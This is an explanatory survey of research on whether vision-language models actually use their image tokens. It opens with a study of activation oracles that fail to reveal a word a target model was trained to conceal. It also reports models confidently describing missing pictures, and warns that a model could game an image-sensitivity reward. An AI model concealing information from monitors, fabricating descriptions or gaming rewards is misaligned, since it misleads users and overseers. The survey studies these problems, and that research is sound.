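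In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model that conceals a word made the oracle worse at finding that word. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each conceal one of five words, then trained oracles on the copies' activations with the usual general-purpose data. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the word when the target model was trained to give hints about it. The results are averaged over several kinds of prompt, including requests for a hint, direct demands for the word and unrelated requests.

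| Target that supplied the oracle's training vectors | Named the word |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| Model with a different hidden word | 71% |
| Model with the same hidden word | 35% |

The blind spot depended on the oracle's training rather than on the target. When a target concealed both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on targets trained to refuse questions about their word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

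The information had still reached the oracle. A linear probe on its late layers identified the hidden word far more often than chance, even though the oracle didn't output it. Removing the LoRA updates from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than removing them from any other range. The failure therefore seems to arise when the oracle turns the information into an answer.

The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because doing so lowered its training loss. The word's trace was present in nearly every example, but the answers to the training questions didn't depend on it. Letting the trace influence the answers would have raised the loss, so gradient descent would have reduced that influence. Training one oracle on many targets with different hidden words, and including questions about those words, would test this explanation, because the trace would then vary between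 examples and help to predict the answer.

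## Image tokens and answers given without looking

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Most are text models that developers have fine-tuned to accept image embeddings as added tokens. The picture usually contains information that the question lacks, but the text model can often guess well without it.

### How a text model receives a picture

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and produces a vector for each one. A small network, called the projection or adapter, maps these vectors into the text model's embedding space. The text model then processes the mapped vectors, called image tokens, in the same sequence as the question. A grid of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 image tokens.

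*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. Developers first freeze the encoder and the text model and train only the projection on captioned pictures. They then train the projection and the text model together on questions and answers about pictures, computing the loss only on the answer.

In both stages, the loss can fall without the model using what is in the picture. While the text model is frozen, the projection could produce the same vectors for every picture, if those vectors made the model write in the style of a caption. Once the text model's weights can change, it can also learn which answers usually follow which questions.

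### Why the loss falls without the picture

A pretrained text model already knows that bananas are usually yellow, and it can predict much of an answer from grammar and the preceding words. Lee and Hwang measured how much the picture adds for each token $a_t$ of an answer:

$$\text{gain}_t=\ln q(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,I)-\ln q(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,\tilde I),$$

where $q$ is the model's probability, $Q$ the question, $I$ the picture and $\tilde I$ a blurred copy. They used LLaVA-1.5 7B, a widely studied open model, after the first training stage. The gain was 6.08 nats for "black", 5.99 for "lying" and 3.59 for "white", but only 0.03 for "a" and 0.01 for "of". Fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss on many tokens without any help from the picture.

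The same measurement shows that the model uses pictures. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the average gain per token was 0.92 nats with a matching picture and 0.41 with a picture of a cat of another colour. With a picture of a dog it was −0.52, meaning the answer was less likely than with a blurred picture.

### Benchmarks that a text model can solve

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six visual benchmarks with and without the pictures, and didn't tell the models when the pictures were missing. Without the pictures, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and they often described the missing pictures in confident detail. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

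These shares include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with pictures and 45% without them on a test with four options per question. It has kept 75% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would give 25%. After subtracting that 25% from both scores, it has kept 20 of 35 points, or 57%.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the test questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This model can't receive pictures, so the questions and answer options must give away many of the answers. The result doesn't show that other models ignore X-rays. Comparing this model with a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same questions with their X-rays would show how much the pictures add.

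Prompt wording also affects scores on a test without pictures. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no picture and asked it to guess.

### Dropping up to three quarters of the image tokens

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted a random quarter, half or three quarters of the image tokens just before they entered the text model. They tested the models on 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a picture. For Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share deleted, but only by about 3% when three quarters were deleted. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted. On 300 questions, 3% is nine answers, so the slight improvements may be due to chance.

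This result has at least three possible explanations: the models ignore the picture, the benchmark's questions can be answered without it, or the remaining tokens still contain enough information. Lan and colleagues' other experiments help distinguish them. The table gives POPE accuracy in per cent, including tests in which they blacked out part or all of the picture.

| Model | Whole picture | 75% of tokens deleted | Half blacked out | 75% blacked out | All black |
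|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | about 92 | 87 | 77 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | about 91 | 87 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | nearly unchanged | 87 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94 | nearly unchanged | 89 | 80 | 57 |

With an all-black picture, accuracy fell to chance or close to it, so the models do use the picture, and the answers can't be worked out from the questions alone. Redundancy is therefore the likely explanation. If an object covers 20 of 576 patches, deleting a random three quarters of the tokens removes all 20 with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Blacking out one continuous area covering three quarters of the picture often hides the whole object, and it lowered the four models' accuracy by 14 to 18 points.

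The encoder may add to the redundancy. It mixes information between patches before any tokens are deleted, so a surviving token can contain traces of deleted ones. Blacking out scattered patches in the original picture would show how much this matters.

Guessing gives 50% on POPE, so Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18 of the 45 points it had above chance when parts of the pictures were blacked out. That is a substantial loss, although Lan and colleagues consider the losses from blacking out small for the amount of picture removed. The model's errors also fit a model that relies on the picture. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, in a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, it answered correctly for about 97% of the absent objects but only 59% of the present ones. Many of the objects it missed were probably hidden.

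### Answers from the rest of the scene

Changing only the object a question asks about gives better evidence that models overlook details. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the exact shape of an object, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" to 94% of questions about whether it was there, compared with 99% before. The outline may have revealed the object. Blacking out the whole rectangle around it lowered the figure to 84%. Qwen3-VL-4B's figure fell further, from 93% to 75% with the shape blacked out and 44% with the rectangle blacked out.

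An image editor was used to replace the object in 117 pictures with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and the other five models did so 27–50% of the time. The question alone can't explain these answers, because most of the models answered "no" to nearly everything when the picture was all black. The models probably inferred the object from the rest of the scene, as one might infer a glove from a baseball field, without using the part of the picture that had been changed.

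*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gives further evidence that image tokens can themselves lead a model to a stereotyped answer. The experiments used pictures that contradict what models learned in training. Masking the image tokens whose content supported the stereotyped answer raised accuracy on all five tasks for both models, and helped more than masking random tokens. If the models had been answering from the text alone, the choice of image tokens wouldn't have mattered.

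Accuracy can also change little when a model loses visual evidence. On questions about objects that were present, blacking out the object's shape lowered the average probability of "yes" from 93% to 77%, but most answers stayed the same. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers as independent of the picture by comparing responses with and without it. The paper treats this label only as a proxy, and the comparison could miss a drop in probability that doesn't change the answer.

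### No image, an empty image and an unrelated image

*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of withholding the correct picture. In the task, a boy and a girl stand at a table with objects that belong to one or the other. The model plays one of the children and chooses among four sentences, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". The prompt states who is speaking, who is looking at the marked object and who owns it. The text therefore determines the answer and, strictly speaking, the picture adds no information.

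| Picture | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Right | at most 0.857 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.703 | 0.391 |
| Empty | 0.633 | 0.422 |
| Unrelated | 0.266 | 0.484 |

With the right picture, Llama scored highest of the seven models, which included GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.826, 0.721 and 0.672 with the right picture and three reworded prompts. Those prompts didn't mention the owner, so GPT-4o had to identify the owner from the picture.

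Each score without the right picture appears to come from 128 questions, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.06. Llama's three scores are therefore hard to tell apart, as are GPT-4o's scores with no picture and with an empty one. GPT-4o's drop to 0.266 is far too large to be chance.

The three conditions give different results because they disturb the model in different ways, as removing, blanking and swapping added tokens do in general. The unrelated picture changes more than an ordinary swap does, because it may not show two children or a table and so can conflict with the prompt.

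GPT-4o could work out most answers from the text, and the right picture added at most 15 points. But an unrelated picture lowered its score almost to the guessing level of 0.25, so it didn't ignore the image tokens. The picture may have misled it, or it may have declined to choose a sentence. It would have had the same score if it had declined 62% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as it did with no picture. Counting the invalid answers would distinguish these possibilities. Either test alone would have been misleading, because GPT-4o seems to depend on the picture much less when it is removed than when it is replaced with an unrelated one.

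Llama did badly in all three conditions and gained at least 37 points from the right picture. This suggests that it needs content specific to the example, but it may need only generic content, in the form of a scene that fits the prompt. When Dong and colleagues put a green square around every object, so that the picture no longer showed which one the question was about, accuracy hardly changed for any model. Removing the owner from the prompt lowered every model's accuracy substantially. Swapping in another picture from the same task would test whether a fitting scene is enough for Llama.

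Among the smaller models, InternVL2.5-4B scored 0.000 with no picture, and Ovis2-8B scored 0.484 with no picture but 0.000 with an empty or unrelated one. Picking sentences at random would score about 0.25, so a score of zero probably means that the model stopped giving valid answers.

#### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the accuracy a model loses when text replaces a picture is due to the change in format rather than to missing information. LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.29% of 4,500 questions about pictures correctly. When they replaced each picture with a written description, accuracy fell to 72.30%. When they replaced the description with a picture generated from it, accuracy rose to 84.36%. The image generator received only the description, so the new picture couldn't contain more information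 about the original than the description did. About 12 of the 16 percentage points lost therefore came from presenting the information as text.

They also found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 39.77% on knowledge and science questions without pictures, while Vicuna, the text model it was built from, scored 53.87%. Adding a generated picture raised LLaVA's score only to 40.05%, so the missing picture is probably not the main reason for the gap. Fine-tuning on pictures may have weakened the text model. A vision-language model's score without a picture is therefore a poor estimate of how well a good text model could answer the same questions.

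### One-word answers and captions

A model needs its image tokens through more layers for some forms of answer than for others. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, deleted all the image tokens after a chosen layer and let the text tokens continue through the remaining layers. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models, asking for different forms of answer about the same pictures.

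Deleting the image tokens in early layers did the least harm to single-token answers, such as the letter of an option. Accuracy fell more when the model had to write both the letter and the text of the answer. Captions got much worse with early deletion and came close to normal only when the image tokens remained until the later layers.

Removing the image tokens after the early layers hurts captions more than single-token answers, probably because a caption needs new details from the picture as it continues. A single-token answer needs only one decision, so the image tokens can be removed once the early layers have copied the relevant facts to the text positions. Each new word in a caption can still attend to the image tokens in the layers before the cut, but the model may not yet have worked out what to describe next in those layers. Scoring may also explain part of the difference, since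 guessing earns some points on multiple-choice questions but none on captions.

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the image tokens' states in late layers with their states from earlier layers, and the captions kept almost exactly the same meaning. The later layers therefore do little further processing of the image tokens themselves, although the text tokens must still attend to them there.

When image tokens were deleted early, models that wrote out their reasoning got fewer final answers right than models that answered directly. Fine-tuning with LoRA to imitate the model with its image tokens intact restored most of the caption quality, except when the tokens were deleted very early. It helped much less on chart questions, where the answer had to match exactly.

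These results limit what the POPE experiments can show. "Yes" and "no" are single-token answers, so a model that does almost as well on POPE with image tokens missing might still need them to write a description.

### Training a model to use the picture

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports large gains from reinforcement learning on a benchmark designed to measure reliance on the wording of questions. The experiment used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. Training changed only LoRA adapters in the language layers of Qwen3.5-4B and left the image encoder frozen. On the benchmark's four types of question, scores rose by 17 to 27 points:

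| Question type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question-guided | 22.2 | 39.3 |
| Subquestion-guided | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| Multi-signal | 34.0 | 60.7 |
| Vision-grounded | 21.5 | 39.3 |

This training takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model has to write several answers to every training question, and each question type had its own adapter. Part of the gain carried over to questions from new sources, so the model learned more than the quirks of its training set. But better formatting and better guesses could also raise these scores. Testing the trained models with swapped pictures would show how much of the gain depends on having the right picture.

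Lee and Hwang change the training data instead. They keep the examples in which the picture lowers the loss most, and compute the loss only on tokens where the picture lowers it enough, so words such as "a" and "of" mostly drop out. They report better use of pictures with much less training data. The method first has to run the partly trained model over the whole dataset twice, once with normal pictures and once with blurred ones. It may also discard useful examples, because a detail that the model can't yet read doesn't lower its loss.

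A more direct approach rewards the difference the image makes. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes running each training example twice, once normally and once with the text blocked from attending to the image tokens, and penalising the model for staying confident in the blocked run. The second run adds compute to every training step. As with *Personality Latents*, the difference can also grow just because the model gets worse when the image is blocked.

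*VisualFLIP* (2026) proposes a similar reward for answers whose probabilities change when a mask covers the relevant part of the picture. It warns that, with much longer training, a model could raise this reward by using unrelated words that happen to be sensitive to the mask. The experiment ran for 2,000 steps on eight H200 GPUs with a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.
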